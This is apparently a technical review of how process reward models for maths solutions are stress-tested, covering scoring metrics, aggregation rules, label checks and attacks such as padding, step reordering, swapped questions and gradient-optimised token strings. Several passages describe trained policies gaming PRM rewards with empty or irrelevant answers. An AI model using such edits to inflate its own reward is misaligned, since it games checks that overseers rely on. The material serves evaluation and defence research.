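| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.07 | No |
| 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 | No |

A trace counts as inflated if its score after the edit is more than 1.1 times its original score. If scores can't exceed 1, a trace that starts above 0.91 can never count, because a 10% rise would take it past the maximum. A PRM that generally gives low scores will therefore tend to have a higher inflation rate than one that gives high scores, even if the same edits move both by the same amount. The measure doesn't work for PRMs whose scores can be negative, because a score of −2 that did not change would count as inflated, since −2 is greater than 1.1 × −2, or −2.2.

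Shihab and Afrin use an absolute threshold, ξ, and set it to zero for their main counts, so any rise in score qualifies as an exploit, even one caused by rounding error. Using the mean of the step scores, they counted 645 exploits for an RLHFlow PRM and 44 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. But the largest gain was only 0.005 for the RLHFlow model, compared with 0.294 for Qwen. A reader who compared only the counts would wrongly conclude that the RLHFlow model is more exploitable.

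They recommend setting the threshold ξ above the numerical error and reporting results at several thresholds. For Qwen, the share of problems with an exploit was 16.8% at a threshold of zero, 8.4% at 0.05 and 2.8% at 0.2. To find the numerical error, a tester can score the same unedited traces twice, in batches of different sizes, and note the largest difference between the scores.

Numerical error sets only the lowest sensible threshold for a score gain. In practice, a gain matters when it can change which trace scores highest, which depends on how far apart the competing scores usually are. A gain of 0.005 is negligible if correct and wrong traces typically differ by 0.3, but not if a PRM scores every trace between 0.98 and 0.99. Measuring the typical gap between the top two traces on unedited problems would give a more practical threshold.

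### The aggregation rule is part of the system

Most of these measures need a single trace score, so they depend on the aggregation rule, which combines the step scores. Shihab and Afrin treat this rule as part of the system under test, because changing it changes the trace score even when every step score stays the same.

Developers have not agreed on how to combine step scores into a single score. *TrajSelector* (2025), a method for choosing among sampled solutions, takes the mean. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) takes the last score. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) takes the minimum, on the grounds that one error invalidates a whole proof. Jia and colleagues multiply the step scores of PRMs that output probabilities, but take the minimum for PRMs that output unrestricted real numbers, for which a product would make little sense.

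On unedited solutions, the sensible rules for combining step scores give similar accuracy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared the last score with the product for four policies, and average Best-of-8 accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* found the mean slightly ahead of the minimum, with only the maximum clearly worse. A developer who looks only at accuracy could reasonably pick any of the sensible rules, but they respond very differently to padding.

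Suppose a trace has k steps with a mean score of r, and someone appends m steps with a mean score of u. The scores now add up to kr + mu, spread over k + m steps, so the mean changes by

(kr + mu)/(k + m) − r = m(u − r)/(k + m)

The mean rises whenever the new steps' average score, u, is higher than the old steps' average, r. Adding more steps brings the gain closer to u − r but never beyond it. Appending steps can't raise the minimum, because the new minimum is the lower of the old minimum and the lowest appended score.

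For example, a trace might have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8, where the 0.3 marks an error. An attacker appends four restatements, and the PRM scores each 0.95.

| Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.825 | +0.125 |
| Last score | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 6.6 | +3.8 |

The formula gives the same result for the mean, 4 × (0.95 − 0.70)/8 = 0.125. If the original trace had twelve steps and the same mean, the four restatements would add only 0.0625, so short traces are easier to inflate this way. A single appended step would produce the full change in the last score.

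The derivation assumes that the new steps don't affect the scores of the old ones. This holds for steps appended at the end, provided the PRM reads from left to right. EST-PRM inserts its restatements between existing steps, so the PRM reads them before scoring the steps that follow, whose scores may change. Shihab and colleagues' version of the formula doesn't account for this. The assumption also may not hold for a PRM such as GPRM, which reads later steps before scoring earlier ones.

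A developer can also combine the scores of different solutions. *SCAN* tests a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and selects the answer with the highest total. This chose correct answers more often than picking the single highest-scoring solution. It should also reduce the effect of a rare exploit, because five correct solutions that score 0.5 each total 2.5, which beats one wrong solution inflated to 0.99. The vote would not give this protection if a policy had learned to inflate the scores of most of its solutions and they agreed on the same wrong answer.

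### What the minimum does not prevent

Appended steps can't raise the minimum, so an attacker can't use high scores to outweigh a low one, but this is only a partial defence. Shihab and Afrin found one exploit against Qwen under the minimum on GSM8K problems and 19 on harder problems from the MATH benchmark, though the largest gain among those 19 was only 0.020. Their edits also change the final answer, and rewriting a step can raise its score, which appending steps cannot do.

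An attacker can reword the lowest-scoring step, as in the baker example, or delete it. Inserting a reassuring sentence before it might also work, since the PRM reads that sentence first. If the PRM gives a high score to every step of a wrong solution, the minimum is already high before any edits.

The minimum also favours traces with fewer steps, because each step is another chance of a low score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained policies on PRM scores and found two extreme cases. Some policies packed the whole solution into one very long step, which the researchers attribute to the baseline they subtracted from the rewards. Others wrote something irrelevant, such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. This second case occurred even when the reward was based on the minimum. Cheng and colleagues explain that a PRM scores each step without seeing later ones, so it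 gives a harmless opening a high score even if no solution follows. A policy in *Reward Under Attack* similarly ended up writing only a one-sentence promise to solve the problem.

Using the lowest step score as the trace score can also penalize correct solutions, especially long ones. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives a very low score to 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. A correct solution of 5 steps then has about a 10% chance of receiving a very low trace score, and one of 20 steps has about a 33% chance. A tester who recommends the minimum should check how often it rejects long correct solutions.

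### One model read in four ways

The disagreement about rules extends to single models. Five studies aggregate the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in four different ways.

| Study | Rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, who built the model | Product | Choosing among answers |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | Last score | Choosing among answers |
| Shihab and colleagues (EST-PRM) | Mean | Label-preserving edits |
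| *Reward Under Attack* | Minimum | Both kinds of edit, gradient attacks and policy training |
| Shihab and Afrin | Mean and minimum | Searching for exploits |

*Reward Under Attack* uses the lowest step score for Qwen's PRM because the model learned to locate the first error, so that score should show whether there is one. For Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the chance of eventual success at each step, the paper uses the last score because it takes the whole solution into account. EST-PRM uses the mean step score for all five of its PRMs, which makes the comparison uniform but may suit some of the models badly.

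These choices limit how far each result generalizes. Shihab and colleagues' finding that added steps often inflate Qwen's scores applies to Qwen when its step scores are averaged. It does not show that the same steps would inflate the product of step scores, which Zhang and colleagues used, and the algebra suggests that appended steps would not. None of the three robustness studies reports attacks on the product. Secondhand accounts of how a model's step scores are combined can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues among work that typically takes the minimum, although Zhang and colleagues state that they multiplied the scores.

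A tester should combine step scores using the same rule that the developer will use. If the developer hasn't chosen a rule, the tester can save every step score and apply each rule later without querying the PRM again. This works for fixed edits but not for searches, because a search keeps whichever edits raise the particular score it is given. Edits found by a search against the mean are weak evidence of the worst that a search against the minimum would find.

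### Checking that the scores are read correctly

Before aggregating step scores, a tester needs code to extract them from the PRM. Shihab and Afrin call this code the reader. PRMs store their scores in different places, so each may need its own reader. For Qwen, they format the trace with the model's template, place a separator after each step, and read the probability of the "correct" class at each separator. For the RLHFlow model, they ask the model after each step whether the step is correct and compare the probabilities of a plus sign and a minus sign as the next word.

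They also tried to test a Skywork-o1 PRM with an incompatible score reader, which failed to find the scores and returned zero for every step of every trace. Because the score was zero before and after each edit, the results table made Skywork look perfectly robust, with no exploits under either the mean or the minimum and a largest gain of 0.000.

Shihab and Afrin noticed the fault, discarded the run and documented it in an appendix. They also discarded the finding that exploits from the other two models did not transfer to Skywork, because the same reader had produced those zeros. In *Reward Under Attack*, Skywork models return ordinary, varying scores, and the smallest of them is easy to exploit.

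A constant zero is fairly easy to spot, but reading the probability of the wrong class, or reading one word too early, could produce scores that vary and look plausible. Shihab and Afrin advise comparing the score reader's output with reference examples from the model's developers before running any attacks. A tester can also confirm that each step has one score and that unedited correct traces usually score higher than unedited wrong ones.

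That last check would flag the RLHFlow model in EST-PRM, whose scores correlated with correctness at only 0.100. The PRM may be weak on those traces, but a bug in the code that reads the scores could produce the same number. Until someone compares the scores with reference outputs, the model's apparent robustness is not informative.

### Checking the labels

A test that uses label-preserving edits depends on those edits actually preserving the label. Shihab and colleagues had three annotators review 500 edited traces without knowing which edit each trace had received or how the PRM had scored it.

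| Edit | Final answer preserved | Reasoning still valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added steps | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confident wording | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Reordering is the riskiest edit because a step can end up using a quantity before it is defined. The researchers removed the traces that the annotators rejected, but the annotators saw only 500. If the sample is representative, about one in nine of the unreviewed reordered traces also contains damaged reasoning. A PRM should lower its score for such a trace, but the test would count the drop as a loss of robustness.

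The gap between the two middle columns also matters. EST-PRM's correctness label depends only on the final answer, which a program compares with the answer key. A PRM judges steps, so it can rightly disagree with that label, for example when two errors cancel out and leave a correct final answer.

Shihab and colleagues created corrupted traces by asking a language model to plant an error in the middle of a correct solution. A PRM might have recognised these traces by a change in style rather than by the mathematics, so they manually reviewed 200 of them. Of these, 98% kept the style of the original, and all reached a wrong answer.

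*Reward Under Attack* uses GPT-4o to check its edits. For edits meant to preserve meaning, GPT-4o checks that the calculations and conclusion are the same. For corruptions, it checks only that the intended change is present. One published example is a solution about remainders with an added assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20. The assumption is unjustified, but it need not make the rest of the solution wrong, so a PRM that ignored it might not be failing badly.

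The researchers then reviewed by hand every pair in which the score had moved by more than 0.5. This catches faulty edits that caused a large change but misses corruptions that did no real damage, because the score hardly moves. Those corruptions are then counted as errors that the PRM overlooked. Reviewing a random sample from each type of edit, as in EST-PRM, avoids this bias.

The label is easier to check for edits that flip a solution's correctness. Shihab and Afrin's program confirms that the original answer matches the key and that the edited one does not, and it discards edits whose answer it can't read. This proves the edited trace is wrong, but not that the added text is coherent enough for a policy to write.

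### Control edits

A control helps show which part of an edit raised a score. Shihab and Afrin first suspected that their persuasive wording was responsible, since the most successful edits added confident "verification" of a wrong answer. They then ran a control with five plainer edits. Three corrupted the solution by altering a number, dropping a step or swapping the terms of a calculation. The other two added filler or restated the goal. All five also added 2 to the last number in the trace, so every answer became wrong in the same way.

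When scores were averaged, the control produced 47 exploits, slightly more than the 44 from the persuasive edits. All 47 came from the two kinds of padding and none from the three corruptions. The exploits therefore didn't require persuasive content, and Shihab and Afrin withdrew their earlier explanation.

EST-PRM uses neutral filler as a control to test whether just any disturbance would confuse the PRM. On Math-Shepherd, filler reduced the correlation with correctness by 0.012, compared with 0.128 for restatements. Shihab and colleagues call the effect of filler statistically insignificant, but it is better described as small, because the range given by their ±0.005 margin excludes zero if it is a 95% interval like their others.

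Filler was nearly harmless in one study and enough for an exploit in the other. The studies tested different PRMs and measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. But a tester can't assume that filler is a neutral control for every PRM. When a trace's score is the mean of its step scores, adding filler raises the score if the filler steps score above the trace's average and lowers it if they score below.

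### Counting problems instead of edits

Shihab and Afrin tested 4,815 edits and found 44 exploits, a rate of less than 1%. The edits were all variations on 107 solutions, one for each problem, and the exploits all came from 18 of those solutions, so the exploit rate per problem is 16.8%. The per-problem rate is more useful for an attacker who can try 45 edits on each solution and needs only one to work.

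The unit also affects the margin of error. If one padded version of a solution fools the PRM, a slightly longer version probably will too, so the second success adds little evidence. Treating all 4,815 edits as independent would make the sample look much larger than it is.

Shihab and Afrin avoid this with a bootstrap over problems. They draw 107 problems at random from the original 107, allowing repeats, and keep all of each problem's edits. They recalculate the exploit rate, repeat this many times, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. The 95% interval for the rate is 10.3% to 24.3%.

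EST-PRM has a similar structure, with 4,687 traces from 1,000 problems. Solutions to the same problem are likely to share features that affect their scores, so bootstrapping individual traces would make the intervals too narrow.

Averages need a stated denominator too. If 18 problems out of 107 are exploited with a gain of 0.1 each and the rest have no gain, the average gain is 0.1 among those 18 and about 0.017 among all 107. Shihab and Afrin report averages of both kinds for different search methods and warn against comparing them.

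The largest gain is the least stable of these statistics because it depends on a single edit and can only grow as the search continues. Shihab and Afrin therefore also report the 95th percentile of the best gain per problem. For Qwen under the mean, this was 0.097, about a third of the maximum. This estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.237.

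## Testing with fixed edits to a solution

The easiest robustness test to run applies a small set of prepared edits to many solutions. The tester collects solutions whose correctness is known, scores them with the reward model, edits each one, checks that the edit had its intended effect, and scores the edited versions. Because the test doesn't search for the most damaging edit, a stable score is weak evidence of robustness. A large unjustified change in score is more informative, because a developer can easily reproduce it.

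### Three edits that should not move the score

EST-PRM, the stress test by Shihab and colleagues, uses three edits: step inflation, reordering and confidence markers. The table illustrates them with a short example, adapted from the paper, in which the first two steps are independent. The steps of the baker's solution can't be reordered, because each uses the result of the previous one.

| Edit | Solution after the edit |
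|---|---|
| None | Let a = 2 × 3 = 6. Let b = 5 − 1 = 4. So a + b = 10. |
| Step inflation | Let a = 2 × 3 = 6. *To restate, we now have a.* Let b = 5 − 1 = 4. *To summarise, we now have a and b.* So a + b = 10. |
| Reordering | Let b = 5 − 1 = 4. Let a = 2 × 3 = 6. So a + b = 10. |
| Confidence markers | *Clearly,* a = 2 × 3 = 6. *By definition,* b = 5 − 1 = 4. *Obviously,* a + b = 10. |

For step inflation, a program picks a template from a small pool and fills it with a paraphrase of the progress so far. For confidence markers, it puts one of seven stock phrases before every step.

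Before reordering steps, the program records which step defines each variable and which steps use it. It allows a move only if every definition still comes before its use. Within those limits, it reverses the order of the steps or moves the step with the highest PRM score to the front or the back. This check can miss a dependency expressed in words, as when a step mentions "the remaining rolls".

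### Which traces and which models

The researchers took 400 problems from MATH-500 (a subset of the MATH benchmark), 400 from GSM8K and 200 from PRMBench. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each of the 1,000 problems, then inserted errors into half of the solutions. The researchers instructed it to make the later steps follow from the mistake, so a corrupted solution contains one false step, followed by steps that are consistent with it and lead to a wrong answer.

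Shihab and colleagues kept 4,687 of the 5,000 traces. They scored each one with five PRMs, averaging the step scores, and with a critic for comparison. The critic was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to read the whole solution and answer 1.0 if every step was right and 0.0 if any was wrong.

They describe the five PRMs as public, but two of the names don't match any PRM that the developers list. One is an 8-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Skywork's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and its model card describes the 8-billion-parameter model in the series as a chat model. The other is "deepseek-math-7b-prm", but DeepSeek's collection of mathematical models contains no PRM.

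These may be labelling mistakes. The Skywork model could be the 7-billion-parameter PRM, and the DeepSeek model could be another developer's PRM with a similar name. But the paper also lists both as "PRM-style" verifiers whose scores come through adapter code, which could extract numbers from a model that nobody trained as a PRM. Until the researchers identify the weights, nobody else can check these two sets of results. The firmer evidence in EST-PRM comes from Math-Shepherd, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the RLHFlow PRM.

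### What the three edits did

Each cell below shows the drop in correlation between scores and correctness, then the share of traces whose score rose by more than 10%. A negative drop means the correlation rose. Asterisks mark the two models whose names are in doubt.

| Model | Correlation before | Step inflation | Reordering | Confidence markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
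| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |
| Skywork* | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek* | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010; not given | 0.014; not given | 0.006; not given |

Reordering cut Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. If half the traces are correct, and scores for correct and wrong traces are normally distributed with the same spread, this means the chance that a random correct trace outscores a random wrong one fell from about 72% to about 63%. Guessing would give 50%.

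Shihab and colleagues conclude that reordering is Math-Shepherd's main weakness and step inflation is Qwen's. The evidence is clear for Qwen, but for Math-Shepherd the 95% intervals for the two edits overlap (0.152 ± 0.038 and 0.128 ± 0.023), so their order could easily be reversed.

Qwen's 47.6% inflation rate is the largest in the study. Qwen's documentation puts each step score between 0 and 1, so traces that started near the maximum could not count as inflated. The inflated traces must have started with lower scores, and if the PRM is at all accurate, such traces are disproportionately wrong. The paper doesn't report the rate separately for correct and wrong traces. A tester should, because padding that mainly raises the scores of wrong traces is much more dangerous than padding that raises all scores.

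Padding can weaken the correlation without raising scores overall. Step inflation lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027 and its correlation by 0.128. If every trace had the same length and gained the same number of restatements with the same scores, each new mean would be the same linear function of the old one, and the correlation would stay at 0.381. The loss must therefore come from differences between traces, such as in their length, in how the PRM scores the restatements, or in how the restatements affect later steps.

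Length clearly has some effect. GSM8K solutions are shorter, so each restatement counts more toward the mean, and Qwen's correlation fell by 0.108 on those problems, compared with 0.089 overall.

The critic's scores barely changed under any edit. It gives the whole solution a single verdict of 0 or 1, so there is no average for padding to dilute, and the score changes only when the verdict flips. Before the edits, its correlation was 0.340, lower than every PRM's except RLHFlow's. Shihab and colleagues treat it as a control and don't recommend replacing PRMs with prompted critics.

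### The RLHFlow result

The RLHFlow PRM's scores were only weakly correlated with correctness before the edits, so the edits had little correlation to remove, which makes the model look like the most robust in the table. Under the same assumptions as before, its correlation of 0.100 means that a correct trace outscores a wrong one about 56% of the time.

Another study suggests that this PRM can do better. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the RLHFlow PRM that EST-PRM cites to choose among eight answers from a small Llama model. This raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 24.8% to 33.0%. A PRM with almost no ability to recognise correct solutions could not have produced that gain.

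Xu and colleagues used the reward model's score for the last step, while Shihab and colleagues averaged its scores for all the steps. The traces also differed, since a much stronger model had planted errors in half of those in EST-PRM. Either difference could explain the gap, as could a bug in the code that extracts the scores.

### How reordering can raise a wrong trace's score

Reordering steps can raise the score of a wrong trace even if the PRM judges every prefix correctly. Suppose the example solution contains the false step a = 2 × 3 = 5, and the PRM gives a low score to every prefix that contains an error. The scores below are invented.

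| Order of steps | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False step, b, sum | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| b, false step, sum | 0.95, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Moving b to the front delays the error, so the PRM scores one more correct prefix. The mean score nearly quadruples, but the minimum and last scores stay the same. The same move would leave a correct trace's mean roughly unchanged, because there is no error to delay.

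Averaging the step scores could explain what Shihab and colleagues observed in Math-Shepherd, where the scores of corrupted traces drifted upwards after reordering while those of correct traces changed little. It may not be the whole explanation, because reordering can also move an error earlier and lower the mean. Shihab and colleagues attribute the effect to rewards that mix a step's content with its position. A tester could separate the two explanations by rescoring the same reordered traces with the minimum or the last score. If the effect disappeared, averaging would be the main cause.

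### Testing the noise theorem

Shihab and colleagues explain the damage from reordering with their formula for random noise, which they prove as a theorem. Let S be the original score, Y the correctness label and η the change that the edit makes to the score. Correlation is covariance divided by the spread of each variable, so the correlation after the edit is

ρ(after) = [Cov(S, Y) + Cov(η, Y)] / (σ_S′ × σ_Y)

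where σ_S′ is the spread of the edited scores and σ_Y is the spread of the labels. The theorem assumes that η is unrelated to both S and Y. The term Cov(η, Y) is then zero, the top of the fraction stays the same, and the correlation falls only because the scores are more spread out.

The algebra is correct, but Math-Shepherd's results don't fit the assumption. If the scores of wrong traces rise and those of correct traces don't change, η is larger when Y is 0, so Cov(η, Y) is negative and the numerator shrinks.

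Reordering raised Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.021. If half the traces are wrong and only their scores changed, those scores rose by about 0.042 on average. How much that increase matters depends on the spread of the original scores, which the paper doesn't give.

| Assumed spread of original scores | Gap between average correct and wrong scores | Gap after the drift | Correlation after the drift alone |
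|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The measured correlation after reordering was 0.229. With a spread of 0.30, the drift would explain a little under half of the loss, and wider scatter would have to explain the rest. With a spread of 0.15, the drift would explain nearly all of the loss. For noise alone to explain it, the spread of the scores would have to grow by about two thirds, which the researchers could check in their data.

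The RLHFlow PRM provides a second test of the theorem, which implies that an initially positive correlation can only fall or stay the same. RLHFlow's correlation rose from 0.100 to 0.159 under step inflation, and it also rose slightly under reordering, the edit the theorem is supposed to describe. Both 95% intervals exclude zero. For this PRM too, the change in score must have been related to correctness or to the original score.

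How a developer should respond depends on whether the change is noise or drift. Random noise tends to cancel out if the developer scores several valid orderings of a solution and averages the results. Averaging would not remove a drift that favours wrong traces, and a policy in training could learn to order its steps to exploit that drift.

### Invalid reorderings and a missing control

Human reviewers rejected 11.3% of the reordered traces they saw. At that rate, 5,000 reordered traces would include 565 invalid ones, but Shihab and colleagues removed only 313 traces for all reasons combined. If the reviewed sample is representative and they reordered every trace, at least 250 invalid ones stayed in the test.

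These traces probably explain only part of the result. A PRM that noticed the damage would lower its scores, whereas Math-Shepherd's average rose.

The researchers also planned two controls, neutral filler and random reordering. Filler had little effect on Math-Shepherd. They report no result for random reordering, the control needed to interpret the largest effect in the study. A PRM that follows the logic should react far more to an order that uses b before defining it than to one that swaps two independent steps. Without that comparison, Math-Shepherd's drop could be a reaction to any unusual order.

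### Eight edits with two opposite expectations

PRM-BiasBench, the benchmark from *Reward Under Attack*, applies eight edits to ProcessBench solutions. GPT-4o writes the edits, four of which should not change the score and four of which should lower it. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using the lowest step score as the solution's score, and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, using the last step's score.

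The last two columns give the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score should stay the same* | | | |
| Rephrasing | "Compute the sum" becomes "Add the numbers together" | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | A one-line division gains an explanation of each move | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | "The height can be expressed as" becomes "the height is" | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
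| Reordering within a step | "Josh had 2 and got 2, so he has 4" becomes "Josh has 4, since he had 2 and got 2" | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| *Score should fall* | | | |
| Question swapped | A solution about walking to work follows a question about a rope | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers changed in the question | The walk becomes 8 miles, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
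| Invented assumption | A step assumes without reason that two numbers exceed 20 | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | The PRM sees only the solution | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rewording the solution hardly changed either PRM's scores. The effects of breaking its logic varied much more. Qwen's score fell sharply when numbers were changed or assumptions were invented, but it stayed mostly intact when the whole question was wrong. On average, Skywork's score changed less than Qwen's for three of the four corruptions.

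The raw changes are not quite comparable between the two PRMs, because a score can't fall by more than its starting value. Qwen's average fall of 0.85 means that its scores for the test traces started at an average of at least 0.85. If Skywork's scores for the same traces started at 0.6, a fall of 0.45 would be three quarters of the starting score. Dividing each change by the starting score would make the comparison fairer.

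### Where the paper contradicts itself

The discussion in *Reward Under Attack* does not match these averages, in which Qwen penalises swapped questions more than Skywork does. According to the discussion, Skywork reliably penalises them, with changes clustering around −0.8, while Qwen largely misses them.

The plot and the summary can't both be right unless they describe different data. With an average change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of Skywork's scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its average.

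The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of how Qwen responds to invented assumptions. The main discussion says many scores fall by a full point while a substantial group doesn't change. This is compatible with the average change of −0.78, which would result if 78% of scores fell by 1 and 22% stayed the same. But an appendix caption says Qwen misses these assumptions. The paper's conclusion says Qwen detects some reasoning errors but misses swapped questions, while Skywork does the opposite. The averages fit this conclusion for invented assumptions but not for swapped questions.

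Until the researchers publish a correction, it is safest to rely on the findings the accounts agree on. Both PRMs gave high scores to many corrupted traces, and they differed in which corruptions they missed. The swapped-question result is not a reliable basis for choosing between Qwen and Skywork, but developers who need that comparison can recompute it from the released benchmark.

The eight edits don't establish the claim in the public summary of *Reward Under Attack* that current PRMs are closer to fluency detectors than to reasoning checkers. The edits leave the text about equally fluent, so they can't show whether fluency controls the score. A direct test would be to add broken grammar and awkward notation to correct solutions and check whether their scores fall. Changing numbers or inventing assumptions had large effects on Qwen's scores even though the traces stayed fluent, which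 also counts against the claim.

### Stable wording, unstable structure

PRM-BiasBench suggests that style has little effect on PRM scores, while EST-PRM suggests that harmless changes can seriously distort them. The two tests differ in what they edit and in several other ways.

| | Rewording in PRM-BiasBench | EST-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Words and clauses inside a step | The number and order of steps, and their opening phrases |
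| How it combines Qwen's step scores | Minimum | Mean |
| Traces | High-scoring, at least for Qwen | Half contain a planted error |
| Main measure | Average change in score | Loss of correlation and share of scores that rise |

Both suites include a reordering edit, but PRM-BiasBench moves clauses within one step, while EST-PRM moves whole steps. Only EST-PRM's version changes which steps the PRM has processed when it gives each score. EST-PRM's confidence markers are the closest match to PRM-BiasBench's rewordings, and the results for these two edits agree. The markers lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by only 0.003, and no model in EST-PRM lost more than 0.020 in correlation.

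The other differences limit how widely the reassuring result applies. A trace that already scores near 1 can score almost no higher. If the rewording tests used the same high-scoring traces as the corruption tests, they show that rewording rarely lowers a good solution's score. They provide little evidence about whether rewording can raise a bad solution's score, which would be more useful for an attacker to know.

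A tester could run both sets of edits on the same traces, half of them correct and half wrong, and apply both aggregation rules to the saved step scores. This would show whether Qwen's stability comes from the kind of edit, from taking the minimum, or from the choice of traces.

### Removing or changing the question

Like PRM-BiasBench, the study by Xu and colleagues includes edits that change only the question. It also includes edits that remove parts of the solution. The researchers tested two Skywork PRMs, along with an outcome model and a PRM from RLHFlow. To measure the effect of an edit, they sampled 32 solutions per question, scored each with the smaller Skywork PRM before and after the edit, and calculated the absolute difference.

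Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Pairing the solution with another question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Of the cuts to the solution, leaving only the final answer changed the scores most. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend on whether a solution is consistent and depend little on whether it follows from the problem.

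Some of this evidence is more favorable to the PRM. When the numbers in the question change, the old solution is usually wrong, so its score should fall sharply. Such a fall also shows that the PRM compares the solution with the question when it has one. Absolute differences hide this because they treat a justified fall and an unjustified rise alike. Removing the question is also a weak test of understanding, because solutions usually repeat the important numbers. A PRM can check the arithmetic in "a third of 24 is 8" without seeing the baker problem.

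Xu and colleagues then used the reward models to choose among answers after the same edits. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM chose among 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the RLHFlow models chose among eight from the small Llama model.

| What the reward model reads | Skywork PRM (%) | RLHFlow PRM (%) | RLHFlow outcome model (%) |
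|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Solution with another question | 65.4 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minor, noting that Skywork's result falls by only 0.4 points. But selection had added just 2.1 points, so removing the question loses about a fifth of the benefit. For the RLHFlow models, the loss is 23% and 29%. The Skywork differences are small enough for chance to matter, but the RLHFlow models show the same pattern with larger differences. The question clearly contributes something, though most of the benefit remains without it.

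Giving the reward models a wrong question does more harm than giving them no question. With a wrong question, both RLHFlow models selected slightly worse answers than using no selection. The Skywork PRM kept about half of its benefit with a wrong question, and lost more when the end of the solution was hidden.

The RLHFlow columns also allow a rare comparison between a PRM and an outcome model of the same size from the same developer, which appear from their names to have similar training data. Neither was consistently more fragile. The PRM lost fewer points than the outcome model when the question was removed (1.9 against 3.0), but more when the second half of the solution was removed (3.3 against 2.6). These results don't show which type is easier to exploit, because none of the edits was designed to raise the score of a wrong answer.

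PRM-BiasBench finds, as Xu and colleagues did, that changed numbers have a larger effect than a swapped question on both PRMs it tests. This seems odd, since a solution about walking to work is a worse answer to a question about a rope than to one about a longer walk. The training data may explain the result. Policies often misread a number but almost never answer a completely different question, so PRMs are trained on many examples of the first error and few of the second.

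A policy in training could exploit this gap by writing a flawless solution to an easier problem. To check for this, a tester can pair each hard question with a correct solution to an easy one and count how many of these pairs score higher than a genuine attempt at the hard question.

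## Testing with gradient-optimised token strings

A fixed edit exposes a weakness only if the tester happens to choose the right one. Someone with the PRM's weights can instead calculate a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each number in the input would affect the score, and then repeatedly adjust the input to raise the score. Researchers have long attacked image classifiers this way. Text is harder to attack because it consists of tokens, the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary, and a tester can't change a token by a small amount.

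*Reward Under Attack* uses gradients to search for one string of tokens that raises a PRM's score on several flawed solutions at once. The string is added to the solutions without changing their existing text, so they stay wrong and any rise in score is inflation.

### From vectors to tokens

A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. The simplest gradient attack adjusts these vectors directly. It can find an input that gets a high score, but most vectors don't match any token, so no policy could write them.

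Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced a way back to text. For each position in the string, the attacker keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model reads the weighted average of their embeddings. If a position gives 0.6 to "so" and 0.4 to "thus", the model reads a vector 40% of the way from "so" to "thus". These probabilities can change gradually, so gradients work on them. They come from the Gumbel-softmax formula:

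p_v = exp((θ_v + g_v)/T) / Σ_u exp((θ_u + g_u)/T)

Here θ_v is an adjustable weight for token v, g_v is random noise, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The noise makes each pass resemble a random draw of one token, and a lower temperature T makes the resemblance closer.

A mixture of tokens may score well even if no single token does, so *Reward Under Attack* adds a penalty for mixtures. In outline, the attack maximises

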